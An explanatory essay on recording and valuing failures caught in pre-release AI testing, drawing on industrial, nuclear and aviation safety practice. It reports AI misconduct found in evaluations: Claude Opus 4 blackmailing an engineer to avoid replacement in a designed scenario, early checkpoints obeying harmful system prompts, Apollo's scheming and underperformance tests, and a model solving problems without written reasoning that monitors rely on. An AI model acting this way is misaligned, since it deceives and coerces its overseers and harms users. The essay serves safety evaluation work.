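# How to document and value the failures that AI evaluations catch before release

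## Why prevented failures are hard to see, and what has to be shown

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model, or a product built on one, before its release to its intended users. Testers ask the model for things it should refuse, attack its safeguards, and give it long tasks to see whether it takes unauthorised steps. They also test whether it has abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, that would call for tighter controls. A finding is a recorded observation that the model or its safeguards failed. A catch is a finding that leads to a fix, restriction, delay or cancellation before release. An escape is a failure that was present at release but discovered only afterwards. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, either by luck or because a later barrier prevented it.

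Developers do much of this work themselves and bring in outside specialists for some of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes a range of tests. Testers inside and outside the company looked for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Staff also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds, ran automated attacks on the model, and simulated its behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of its coding tool. In that simulation, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This difference does not show how much harm the additional flagged behaviour would have caused.

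Governments also test models. According to the newsletter Transformer, Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own evaluation of Astra and found that the model could solve, without writing out any reasoning, mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. This matters for safety because much of OpenAI's monitoring rests on the assumption that a model has to reason in writing to do anything hard. The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the Commerce Department. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

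The people who must judge the value of AI evaluations mostly don't run them. Executives set release dates, boards answer for the company's risks, and foundations, ministers and legislators decide whether to fund outside testers. In June 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill to put the federal testing centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Legislators weighing such a bill get little information from the government. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that it had not released the text. By November the testing centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI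 safety* (2026).

### Why prevention earns little credit

When an evaluation prevents a failure, the public sees either an uneventful release or no release. A release would also be uneventful if the model had no fault, or had one that nobody triggered, so outsiders cannot tell these cases apart. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The public could not observe what that version would have done.

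The expense and delay of evaluation, by contrast, are easy to see. Salaries and computing bills appear in the accounts, and the whole company notices a later launch date. OpenAI had already slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) examines how this lopsidedness reinforces itself inside an organisation. Repenning and Sterman wanted to know why companies keep abandoning quality programmes that demonstrably work. Over a decade, they carried out more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, and built a simulation model of the pattern they saw, which they call the capability trap.

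In the model, output equals the hours people work times the capability of the process, meaning how much usable work an hour yields. Time spent on improvement raises capability after a delay, while wear, obsolescence and neglect reduce it. When output falls short of its target, managers can either press people to work more or invest in improving the process. A 20% longer working week might bring 20% more output straight away, but the gain ends when the overtime ends. An improvement raises the output of every later hour, but only after months, or after several years for something as complicated as product development. Managers therefore press people to work more. Once people have given up their breaks and evenings, they take the extra hours from maintenance, documentation, training and finding the root causes of defects, because no other hours are left.

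Skipping maintenance looks like success for a while because capability does not drop immediately. Supervisors get what Repenning and Sterman call a "grace period" of higher output and lower costs. Then yields slip, the gap between target and output reopens, and managers repeat the remedy that worked last time. The delay also misleads them about how well the remedy works. In one illustration, pressure yields six more productive hours per worker per week, two from extra effort and four from improvement time that workers have quietly dropped. The manager sees only the total, attributes it all to the pressure, and so overestimates its effect by a factor of three.

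Promotion then reinforces the pattern, because a company that depends on firefighting rewards the people who rescue troubled projects. They become its senior managers and favour people like themselves. The study takes its title from an engineer at a car company, who said, "Nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened." Engineers also learned to conceal faults. At one firm they called the weekly progress review the "liars' club" because each of them hid known defects, hoping someone else's would surface first.

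Case studies, and a simulation built to fit them, are better evidence of how the trap works than of how common it is. Applying it to AI evaluation also goes beyond what Repenning and Sterman studied. If anything, the trap should be harder to escape in AI evaluation than in a factory, where neglected maintenance lowers yield, which somebody measures every day. A developer that cuts back its testing may notice nothing for many releases if the failures that testing would have caught are rare, and the managers who made the cuts could be gone before the grace period ends.

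Voters face a similar difficulty when they judge governments, and there are data on how they vote. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched county results from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each. They separated relief, which the government pays after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. Their regression compared each county with itself over time and controlled for national swings, disaster damage, and the incumbent party's previous vote in the county.

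Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet the same study estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved, on average, about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 over the long run. The next project would probably save less than the average, since governments tend to do the most urgent ones first. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

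Healy and Malhotra list voters' inability to see a prevented flood as one of several possible reasons why spending on prevention wins no votes, but they did not test it directly. One of their results does not fit well with this explanation. Relief spending for collective purposes such as clearing debris, which anyone can see, also won no votes, while relief paid to individuals did.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, doubt that voters are indifferent to prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% the reverse, and prevention still led after respondents read the case for each side. *Prevention or relief?* (2026), an experiment in the journal *Disasters*, likewise found no greater support for relief. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may fail to reward prevention because they lack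 information about it, since relief follows an event that is in the news and prevention usually does not. Their sample was not random, and respondents gave up nothing by favoring prevention, but they also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention pass about as often as other measures.

The two sets of results are compatible. People can want prevention and still fail to reward it, because nobody has shown them who prevented what. Healy and Malhotra offer one piece of evidence for this. In the late 1990s, the federal emergency agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness projects that involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, the president's party, was 1.9 points more favorable in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, since the counties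 may have differed in other ways.

Boards and ministers are in a better position than voters because they can demand evidence before approving a budget, though it helps to know what evidence to demand.

### Five links

The counterfactual value of an evaluation is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Only what happened is on record, so an evaluation team has to argue for what would have happened otherwise by establishing five things about each catch. If any of these does not hold at all, the catch prevented nothing.

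1. The failure was real. The model would have done the same thing in actual use. A misgraded answer does not qualify, nor does behaviour that appears only under conditions no user could create.
2. Nothing else would have caught it in time. Another team's test, a filter around the model or a trial with a few hundred customers might have exposed the same fault before it hurt anyone. The findings that no other check would have made in time are a test's unique contribution.
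3. Someone acted on it. If the finding sat in a report while the model shipped unchanged, the test produced knowledge and no protection.
4. The action worked. A patch can block the exact prompts that the testers used and leave close variants open.
5. Harm would have followed. Some real failures are merely embarrassing, and some dangerous ones need a skilled and malicious user who may never turn up.

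All five concern failures that the test found, not how many it missed. The detection rate is the share of the failures present that a test finds. A team can make an excellent case for every failure it caught and still have a poor detection rate.

### The formula

The five links translate into an estimate of what one catch was worth:

V = u × f × (r × N × h)

The bracket holds the headline value, the harm attributed to the failure before any discount. V is the adjusted value, after discounts for other checks that would have worked and for a fix that only partly worked. The terms are these:

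- r is the number of failures per use. If the model goes wrong in one conversation out of 20,000, r is 0.00005.
- N is the number of uses that would have gone by before someone found the failure anyway, for instance through complaints or monitoring.
- h is the average cost of one failure, to whoever bears it.
- u is the chance, between 0 and 1, that no other check would have caught the failure before it did harm.
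- f is the share of the harm that the fix removed. It is 1 if the fix ended the problem and 0 if nobody did anything.

Whether the failure was real shows up in r, and whether harm would have followed depends on r, N and h together.

In an invented example, a retailer's service assistant reveals another customer's order details in one conversation out of 20,000. It handles 100,000 conversations a day, and complaints would have exposed the fault after ten days, so N is a million and the expected number of leaks is 50. At $2,000 per leak, the headline value is $100,000. The team estimates a 40% chance that nothing else would have caught the fault, and a retest after the fix shows 75% fewer leaks. V is then 0.4 × 0.75 × $100,000, or $30,000.

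The team then subtracts the costs of testing and delay from V. If the test cost $8,000 and the launch slipped by two days at $5,000 a day, the net gain is $12,000. If the team had set u at 0.1, V would have been $7,500 and the result would have been a loss of $10,500. A yearly total has to include the cost of every test that found nothing. It leaves out the value of a clean result as reassurance, so it somewhat understates the value of evaluation.

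Some of the terms can be known much more reliably than others. Staff hours and computing bills are on record, but the cost of a delay has to be estimated from a sales forecast. A team can measure f by running the test again after the fix, preferably with new attacks as well as the old ones. It can measure r in the test, but has to judge how closely the test resembles real use. To estimate N, it can take the traffic from a similar product and the time to discovery from the dates of earlier escapes, if those were recorded. Past incidents give a fair idea of h for refunds or data leaks, but almost no idea of it for an unprecedented catastrophe.

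Of the terms, u depends most on judgement, because it concerns checks that had no opportunity to catch the failure once the evaluation had caught it. It is also the easiest to set at 1 without noticing, because leaving it out has the same effect.

It is easy to count the same safeguard in both u and N. Checks that would have stopped the failure before any harm belong in u, and discovery after the harm has begun belongs in N. A sceptic who lowers both because monitoring would have caught the problem has applied one discount twice. The opposite error is to overstate the harm prevented by combining a high r with months of undisturbed use. The two could hardly occur together, because a fault that appears in every tenth conversation would come to light within hours of release. The estimates have to assume the same course of events.

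## Recording a finding when it is made

Most of the evidence for the five links is available on the day a tester finds a failure but is hard to recover a year later. By then the developer may have deleted the checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training), the release date may have moved, and people may have forgotten which other teams were testing what. A defect-discovery record is a short form on which the tester records this evidence immediately, using one form for each failure.

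On the day of the finding, the tester fills in seven fields and makes one forecast. Four more fields stay blank until the information for them is available. Every entry has a date and a name, and nobody edits an old entry. Corrections go underneath as new entries, so that readers can see what the tester wrote before the release decision and what was added after it.

### The first day

The record begins with the exact identifier of the checkpoint tested, so that a reader can check whether the failure was in anything the company might have released. Anthropic tested many checkpoints of its model Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which describes the model's tests and remaining risks, the earliest checkpoints were often incoherent and would state goals ranging from silly to malicious, while the final model typically stated only harmless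 ones. Ordinary further training can remove such a fault whether or not anyone has tested for it. Outside testers also need to record which checkpoint they tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) state in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that one of their four models was a pre-release snapshot, so readers know that the released product may behave differently.

The record next describes the test, including the prompts, settings and version of the grading software, in enough detail for a stranger to repeat it. It also identifies who ran the test, so that a reader can see whether the tester had a stake in the result. The record includes the date to show which team found the failure first and how long before the planned release.

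The tester records the number of failures, the number of attempts and the conditions so that others can reproduce the finding. Three leaks in 60,000 simulated conversations and one leak in 20,000 give the same rate, but the larger sample gives a more precise estimate. The conditions matter because testers often build a situation to provoke the failure. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Opus 4 learned from company emails that an engineer was about to replace it with another AI system and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails described a replacement that shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. The 84% therefore applies only to that scenario and is not an estimate of r, the rate of failures in actual use.

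The team should write down its severity scale before testing starts and base it on the harm a failure would do in use, because a team that chooses the scale afterwards can inflate the grade. Severity is also easy to confuse with urgency. For ordinary software, Chillarege and Prasad (2002), in *Test and Development Process Retrospective*, use priority for how badly the testers need a fix before they can carry on, and severity for the impact of the fault. A crash that halts an overnight test run is urgent, but its severity is low if customers would never notice it. Even a fixed scale gives comparable grades only if the test stays the same. Anthropic had another model score each of its automated audit conversations from 1 to 10 on ten dimensions, and cautions that the absolute scores depend on a largely arbitrary choice of test instructions. Comparisons between models tested with the same instructions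 are safer.

The last two fields record the release plan and the tests running elsewhere on the day of the finding. The release plan includes the intended date, the version due to ship, the filters and monitors planned around it, and the checks it still had to pass. A reader can use it to judge whether the fault had any chance of reaching users. The list of other tests notes whether each covered the same behaviour and whether the teams were sharing results. A team can use this list to help estimate u, the discount for other checks, but can do so properly only by comparing what overlapping tests found.

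### Would this have shipped?

The forecast question should be worded carefully: "If we had not run this test, what is the chance that the model would have been released with this fault?" The tester answers with a percentage and a sentence of reasons. Someone responsible for the release should also answer, before the two discuss their answers. These answers are an upper bound on u, because a filter or a monitor could still have stopped the fault after release and before any harm.

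Both people have to write their answers before they know the outcome, including the release decision, the cause of the fault and the results of the other tests. Otherwise hindsight bias affects their answers, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was more likely than they would have thought beforehand.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), the reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes, different for each group, as what had really happened, so three of the four read a false ending. Fischhoff ran this experiment six times, using four events.

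In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher average probability than students who had read no ending. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. For example, students who had read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Reading that an outcome happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it on average, and the effect was strongest for outcomes that had looked unlikely.

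Telling people to disregard the ending hardly helped. In the second experiment, 80 students read an ending and tried to answer as if they hadn't. They still rated that ending 9.2 points more likely than students who didn't know it, and the gap was not significantly smaller than for students who made no attempt to disregard it. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students who didn't know the ending had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who didn't. An auditor who asks next year what the release committee would have decided is in much the same position as these students.

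Relying on the testers' memory of what they thought is also risky. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants in a related study estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the visits, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities than they actually had to the others.

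FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 study, two of which failed. The researchers behind one of the failed attempts, from 2025, concluded that the experiment replicates poorly. The successful attempt, from 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the second experiment, which is the closest to a tester trying to set the outcome aside. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain. I would still date the forecast even if the bias were zero, because a budget committee cannot tell whether a recollection is honest.

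Fischhoff did not study prevented events, for which hindsight bias could work in either direction. After a fix and an uneventful release, people can easily believe they would never have shipped the fault, so catching it looks worthless. If a competitor's model then causes a scandal through the same fault, the same people may feel sure that their own model would have caused one too.

### Cause, fix and trigger

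The four remaining fields are filled in over the following weeks and months. The person who makes the fix writes down the root cause. *Robot Orthogonal Defect Classification* describes how robot builders who skip this step fix defects quickly and forget them, and how some defects keep coming back because nobody properly recorded the cause. The action field records what changed, when, and who made the decision, so that a reader can confirm that the finding led to a change. The retest has to use the version that will ship, and its result gives f, the share of the harm that the fix removed. The recurrence field holds the date of every later check, including those that found nothing ("None found by 1 March"), because an empty field could mean that nobody looked.

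Much of what a team can learn from its findings comes from tallying them, which is hard to do with free-text entries. Around 1990, IBM worked out a method for tallying software defects. *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) gives each defect two short codes, one for its type and one for its trigger.

After correcting the defect, the programmer assigns it one of eight types, based on what the correction consisted of. A function defect affects a significant capability and needs a formal design change, while an assignment defect takes a few lines of code to fix, such as setting a starting value. A checking defect is a failure to validate data before using it. The other types are interface, timing, algorithm, documentation, and build (mistakes in managing versions and changes). The programmer also notes whether something was missing or incorrect. Chillarege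 and colleagues regard asking programmers at which stage of development a defect arose as an opinion survey. Programmers know what they have just changed but can only guess where in the process things went wrong. Analysts infer the stage later from all the defects together. Function defects point to high-level design, and timing defects to low-level design.

The mix of defect types should change as a product matures, with function defects turning up early and few left by the final system test. In one IBM component, function defects instead rose to almost half of all defects in the last period of testing. This pattern meant that the design needed another review, although the natural response would have been more testing. The example is open to the hindsight bias that Fischhoff described, because IBM's researchers picked the component knowing that its development had gone badly, and then showed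 that the codes would have given a warning.

The trigger is the condition that brought the defect to the surface, and it is more informative about the testing. For a class of faults that corrupted computer memory in IBM customers' systems, the main trigger was boundary conditions (values at the edge of what a program allows), and timing accounted for only 12.4% of the faults. IBM's engineers had commonly believed that timing was the main trigger, and would have tested on many hardware configurations as a result. Inspecting the code for boundary conditions would find more of these faults for the same money or less.

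A missing trigger can be just as useful. In the design review of a product that had to work closely with other products, reviewers reported no interface defects of the kind found by checking compatibility with them. Either the design was excellent or the review was inadequate. The team found that the reviewers lacked experience with the other products, and held a second review. Chillarege and colleagues also compare triggers before and after release. If customers run into defects under conditions that rarely exposed any in testing, the tests don't cover those conditions well enough.

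Such counts can also show who is responsible for a delay. Chillarege and Prasad examined about 1,000 defects from the testing of a business application. The testing had taken longer than expected, and people in the company thought it had been slow. In the first 40 days, about 70% of the defects stopped testing until someone fixed them. Over the whole period, more than half had the simplest trigger, plain use of a single function. Code inspection or unit tests should have caught many of these earlier, so the testers had spent their time on faults that developers should not have passed on to them.

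Chillarege and colleagues found that coding a defect took from under a minute to four minutes, after about three hours of training. But the quality of the codes depends on the people entering them. *Monitoring and Improving the Quality of ODC Data*, a case study by Saraiya, Lohner and Baik involving Motorola, lists poor records that lead to wrong analysis as one of the obstacles to using the method in a large organisation.

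The eight types describe program code, so an AI team needs its own lists of types and triggers. The type could record how the team fixed the failure: by restoring or adding training data, changing what training rewards, rewriting the model's standing instructions, adding a filter, withdrawing a feature, or correcting the test itself. Triggers could include an ordinary request, a harmful instruction from an app's developer, a very long conversation, and access to tools. If ordinary requests triggered most of the failures caught, the team could probably find them earlier with automated tests and give its specialists harder work.

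One of Anthropic's findings shows why the trigger is worth coding. Before release, Opus 4 seemed to handle simulated users with delusions well, largely because it rebutted their claims early in the conversation. Anthropic (2025), in a risk report finalised in October, describes a larger investigation after release, in which the model became less reliable and more inclined to affirm the delusion when the simulated user kept insisting. The trigger was persistence over a long conversation, which the earlier tests had underweighted.

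### A specimen record

The best-documented failure of Opus 4 concerned system prompts, the instructions that a developer sets at the start of a conversation. When a system prompt asked for harmful behaviour, early checkpoints often complied. Anthropic reports that in simulations they placed orders for fentanyl and stolen identities and tried at length to find weapons-grade nuclear material. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early checkpoint under contract and advised against deploying it "either internally or externally". While investigating the compliance problem, Anthropic discovered that it had mistakenly left out the only finetuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. (Finetuning is the later training that shapes a model's behaviour.) Anthropic did not think this was the only cause, and it had to make several other kinds of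 change to its training methods to fix the problem.

Three other documents fill some of the gaps. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists what the organisation tested. Scheming here means pursuing a goal by covert or deceptive means. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, from June 2025, compares the early checkpoint with the released model. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports on later tests. The following record draws on all three.

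| Field | Entry from public sources | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | An early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 | Its identifier; whether Anthropic and Apollo saw the failure in exactly the same one |
| Test and tester | Harmful system prompts (Anthropic); sabotage, strategic deception, scheming and deliberate underperformance (Apollo) | Full details of Apollo's tests, which Anthropic did not receive either |
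| Date | Before the release in May 2025 | The day |
| Reproduction | Compliance "in almost every case" with prompts for apps that deceive their users | Failures and attempts |
| Severity | Among the "most concerning issues" that Anthropic observed | A grade on a scale fixed beforehand |
| Release plan that day | None | Everything |
| Forecast: would it have shipped? | None | Everything |
| Other tests running | Anthropic's own, which had largely shown the same things as Apollo's | Which team saw the problem first |
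| Root cause | A missing dataset, in part | The other causes |
| Action | Anthropic restored the dataset and changed its finetuning in several ways | Dates; how much each change contributed |
| Retest | Anthropic: harmful compliance now very rare. Apollo: mixed results on the released model | Results from Apollo's tests before release |
| Recurrence | Scheming-like behaviour in Opus 4 in later tests by OpenAI and Apollo, according to Digital Watch | How often harmful compliance occurred in actual use |

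Readers could not tell from the system card alone whether Apollo ever tested the final version. Anthropic wrote that it had no results from the same tests, but believed, based on similar scenarios of its own, that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. Apollo Research's later comparison only partly supports this. When the prompt gave the model no goal, or a goal without further pressure, scheming fell by about half but remained more common than in any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. When the prompt told the model to pursue its goal above everything else, scheming did not change significantly. Apollo cautions that results under such pressure mix what a model can do with what it is inclined to do.

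On Anthropic's test with deceptive apps, however, the final model returned to the much lower level of earlier Claude models. So f might be close to 1, about a half, or near zero depending on the test, and the retest field needs a separate line for each test.

The overlap between the two sets of tests limits how much credit Apollo's tests deserve for the fix. Anthropic had already seen most of the same behaviour, and it attributed Apollo's results largely, though not entirely, to the problem with system prompts. It is harder to say whether anything else would have exposed that problem. Shortly before launch, Anthropic asked employees to spend at least an hour each exploring Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4. It collected more than 100 formal reports, none of which raised a major new concern about the models' alignment. But the employees were using nearly final versions, in which Anthropic had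 already largely fixed the problem, so their reports don't show what they would have found without the earlier tests.

The empty release plan is the biggest obstacle to estimating the finding's value. A transcript that Apollo Research published contains a fictional date, 29 April 2025, of the kind Apollo generates to make its scenarios believable. The date falls about three weeks before the release, but it doesn't show that the warning came late. Apollo did not know how Anthropic had trained the checkpoint or what safeguards would surround it, and it remains unsure whether its advice was right or too cautious. It has since written that it should have recommended finding the source of the scheming and doing more safety training before any deployment. Anthropic may have intended to do that with an early checkpoint, and the public record does not show whether it considered releasing this one.

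## Reporting and grading near misses

The defect-discovery record suits failures that testers find, but near misses are worth recording too. They show how a model behaves in real work, which tests can only imitate, and whether the filters and monitors that back up those tests are effective.

A company can easily lose track of near misses. *You're missing your near misses* (2025), a post on the software engineering blog Surfing Complexity, explains that near misses all have zero severity, so nobody can rank them by the damage they did, and that often only a handful of employees know one happened. A team therefore needs a rule for recognising a near miss and a way to grade how close it came to causing damage.

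### Catch, near miss or incident

Some fields define near misses broadly. The National Academies' report on American health care, *Patient Safety* (2004), includes any act or omission that could have harmed a patient but did not "as a result of chance, prevention, or mitigation". By that definition, a wrong dose that a pharmacist spots before it leaves the pharmacy is a near miss. An AI team using the same definition would have to count many of the failures it catches in testing as near misses, and the total would no longer show how often failures had got past the tests.

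Three questions, taken in order, keep the categories apart:

1. Did the model's action harm anyone or anything outside the test? If so, it is an incident, even if it happened during a test.
2. If not, could it have done serious harm, given the access the model actually had that day? If so, it is a near miss.
3. If neither, and it came up in a test before release, it is an ordinary finding, or a catch if the team acted on it before release.

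In the earlier example of the retailer's service assistant, testers have a finding if they see it reveal an invented customer's order. If it reveals a real customer's order during a trial with 200 people, but a filter deletes the reply before anyone reads it, that is a near miss. If one of the 200 reads the reply, it is an incident, however small the trial.

Suppose instead that the testers had loaded real customer records by mistake, and that only they saw the leak. People could reasonably disagree about whether this was a finding or a near miss. The team should put a doubtful case in whichever category reflects worse on it and record why, because it has an incentive to choose the more flattering one. An incident can also be a near miss for something worse, in which case its record needs one line for the harm done and another for the harm that nearly followed.

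### The chance of a melted core

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which part of a reactor core melted. For each serious event at a nuclear plant, the programme's analysts calculate how likely it was to end in core damage. They take everything that went wrong as given, but assign each pump, generator and operator action that worked its usual chance of failing. A computer model of the plant combines these chances into one probability.

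For a hidden fault, such as a backup pump that was broken for two months when nobody needed it, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over that time. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event or fault generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, though the threshold can be higher for events that shut a reactor down. A precursor is "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000, and the agency reports significant precursors to Congress.

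The storm that hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020 came close to the top grade. The reactor was running at 82% power when winds of more than 100 miles an hour damaged all six of the plant's outside power connections. The reactor shut down, and two emergency diesel generators powered the safety equipment until operators restored outside power about 25 hours later. Storm debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water system and operators had to bypass it, but the generator kept running.

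The NRC's *Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds* (2021) put the chance of core damage at 8 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 1,250. In the most likely path to damage, which made up about 35% of that chance, both generators would have failed, both high-pressure systems that could still have put water into the reactor would then have failed, and operators would not have restored power within 30 minutes. Inspectors found no violation of more than minor significance. The grade measures how close the plant came to an accident, whether or not anyone did anything wrong.

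The same analysis also estimated how much an unused safeguard reduced the risk. American plants keep portable pumps and generators, known as FLEX equipment, for a long loss of power. After the storm, staff at Duane Arnold discussed moving this equipment into position but decided against it. The analysts calculated that the chance of core damage would have been about ten times higher had the equipment not been available. An AI evaluation team would like to have this kind of figure because it compares the same event with and without one safeguard.

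It also depends on what the analysts assumed about that barrier, because they had no settled reliability data for the portable equipment. A national laboratory's review of industry figures suggested that portable generators failed to start three to ten times as often as permanent ones. The analysts therefore assumed that FLEX equipment failed three times as often as permanent equipment, and they named this multiplier as a key uncertainty. They also allowed for both cooling-water strainers clogging together, since the same debris was reaching both.

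An AI team can use this reasoning on a small scale. Suppose the assistant includes a customer's address in a reply to someone else, and a filter stops it. In tests, the filter misses 10% of such replies, and an employee who reviews the replies that pass the filter misses half of the remaining leaks. A leak like this one then has a 5% chance (0.1 × 0.5) of reaching a customer, provided the two checks fail independently. If an oddly formatted address fools both of them, the chance could be as high as 10%. The team learns more by measuring the filter's miss rate than by recording that the filter worked this time.

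Few events get a full analysis. A contractor screens 100 to 200 plant reports a year and drops about 85% of them. A second analyst checks the rest, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on each precursor before the agency finalises it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that 262 of the 63,005 events and conditions evaluated between 1969 and 2005 exceeded one in a million. An AI developer would need a similar screening process, but would have to build it without decades of failure data on its components.

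### Two questions about a flight

Airlines have a faster method, called Event Risk Classification, that needs no model of the aircraft. A group of aviation safety specialists designed it around 2008. An analyst answers two questions about a past event. If the event had turned into an accident, what would the most credible accident have been? How effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that accident? The two answers determine the event's box in a matrix.

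| Most credible accident | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: aircraft lost, or three or more deaths | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2,500 |
| Major: one or two deaths, several serious injuries, or major damage | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a hypothetical example, an airliner descends through cloud towards a ridge because the crew has set the wrong altitude. The automatic terrain warning sounds, and the pilots climb away. Everyone lands safely and the aircraft is undamaged. The most credible accident was a crash into the ridge, so the analyst uses the top row. Neither air traffic control nor the crew had noticed the error, so the terrain warning was the only barrier left, and it worked with seconds to spare. The analyst rates the remaining barriers as minimal, and the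 event scores 502.

If the warning had been broken and the pilots had seen the ridge through a chance gap in the cloud, only luck would have prevented the crash, and the score would be 2,500. If a controller had corrected the altitude ten minutes from the ridge, with the terrain warning still available as a backup, the score would be 50. The three flights have the same outcome, so a log of damage would treat them as equal.

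To answer the first question, the analyst looks for the most credible accident, which may be milder than the worst imaginable one. Almost any AI failure could lead to catastrophe through a long enough chain of events, so a team that looked for the worst case would put almost every failure in the top row and couldn't tell which to deal with first.

*Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), guidance from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, finds the method simple and less subjective than an ordinary risk matrix, because nobody has to guess how likely the event was. Judging the barriers still takes expertise. The guidance also notes that the method assumes accidents follow a single chain of causes, that nobody has reviewed it since 2010, and that its designers meant it only for aviation. An AI team can borrow the two questions but would have to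 set its own scores, because the existing ones reflect how much worse aviation specialists thought one kind of accident was than another.

ICAO also describes adding up the scores to track risk over time. The totals need careful interpretation because twenty-five events scored at 102 add up to slightly more than one scored at 2,500, though a safety manager might worry far more about the single event. The total also rises when staff start reporting more events, even if flying has become no more dangerous.

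### Getting people to report

Neither grade is useful if nobody reports the event, and people who know about a near miss often have reason to keep quiet. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has run since 1976, addresses this by separating reporting from punishment. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which has no power over their licences, instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration, which funds the system and can punish pilots. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the public database.

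Pilots who report a violation also get limited immunity. If the aviation authority later learns of the violation another way, it can still record the violation but will waive the fine or licence suspension. The pilot must have reported within ten days and committed no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or lack of competence.

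The system has collected more than two million reports and now receives roughly 100,000 a year, but they can't show how often a problem occurs. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports depends on how many people noticed the problem, knew about the system and thought reporting was worth their time. Twice as many reports about a runway may mean that it is twice as dangerous, or that a safety campaign at the local airport prompted more people to report. Immunity also affects which events get reported, because a pilot whose altitude error showed up on a controller's radar has more to gain from reporting than one whose mistake nobody saw. NASA warns users that the count for a type of event is at best a minimum.

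For the same reason, a developer should not use its count of reported near misses as r, the failure rate in the formula for a catch's value. The reports are valuable because they describe how things went wrong. *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (Shrishak, 2023) argues for AI near-miss reporting modelled on aviation, because existing catalogues of AI incidents rely on the news media. Journalists can seldom report a failure that a filter stopped inside a company. The closest equivalent to NASA's role within a developer would be a safety team that receives reports and does not answer to the manager responsible for the release date.

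### Why a lucky escape reassures people

Showing near misses to executives may make them less cautious. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have studied this effect since the 2000s. In their first experiment, reported in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. They rated the manager who escaped failure by luck similarly to the successful one, and rated both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed.

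Dillon and Tinsley next tested how people act on such information. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover and had to decide how much risk of wheel damage to accept. Everyone read the same figures on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the rover's probability of failure.

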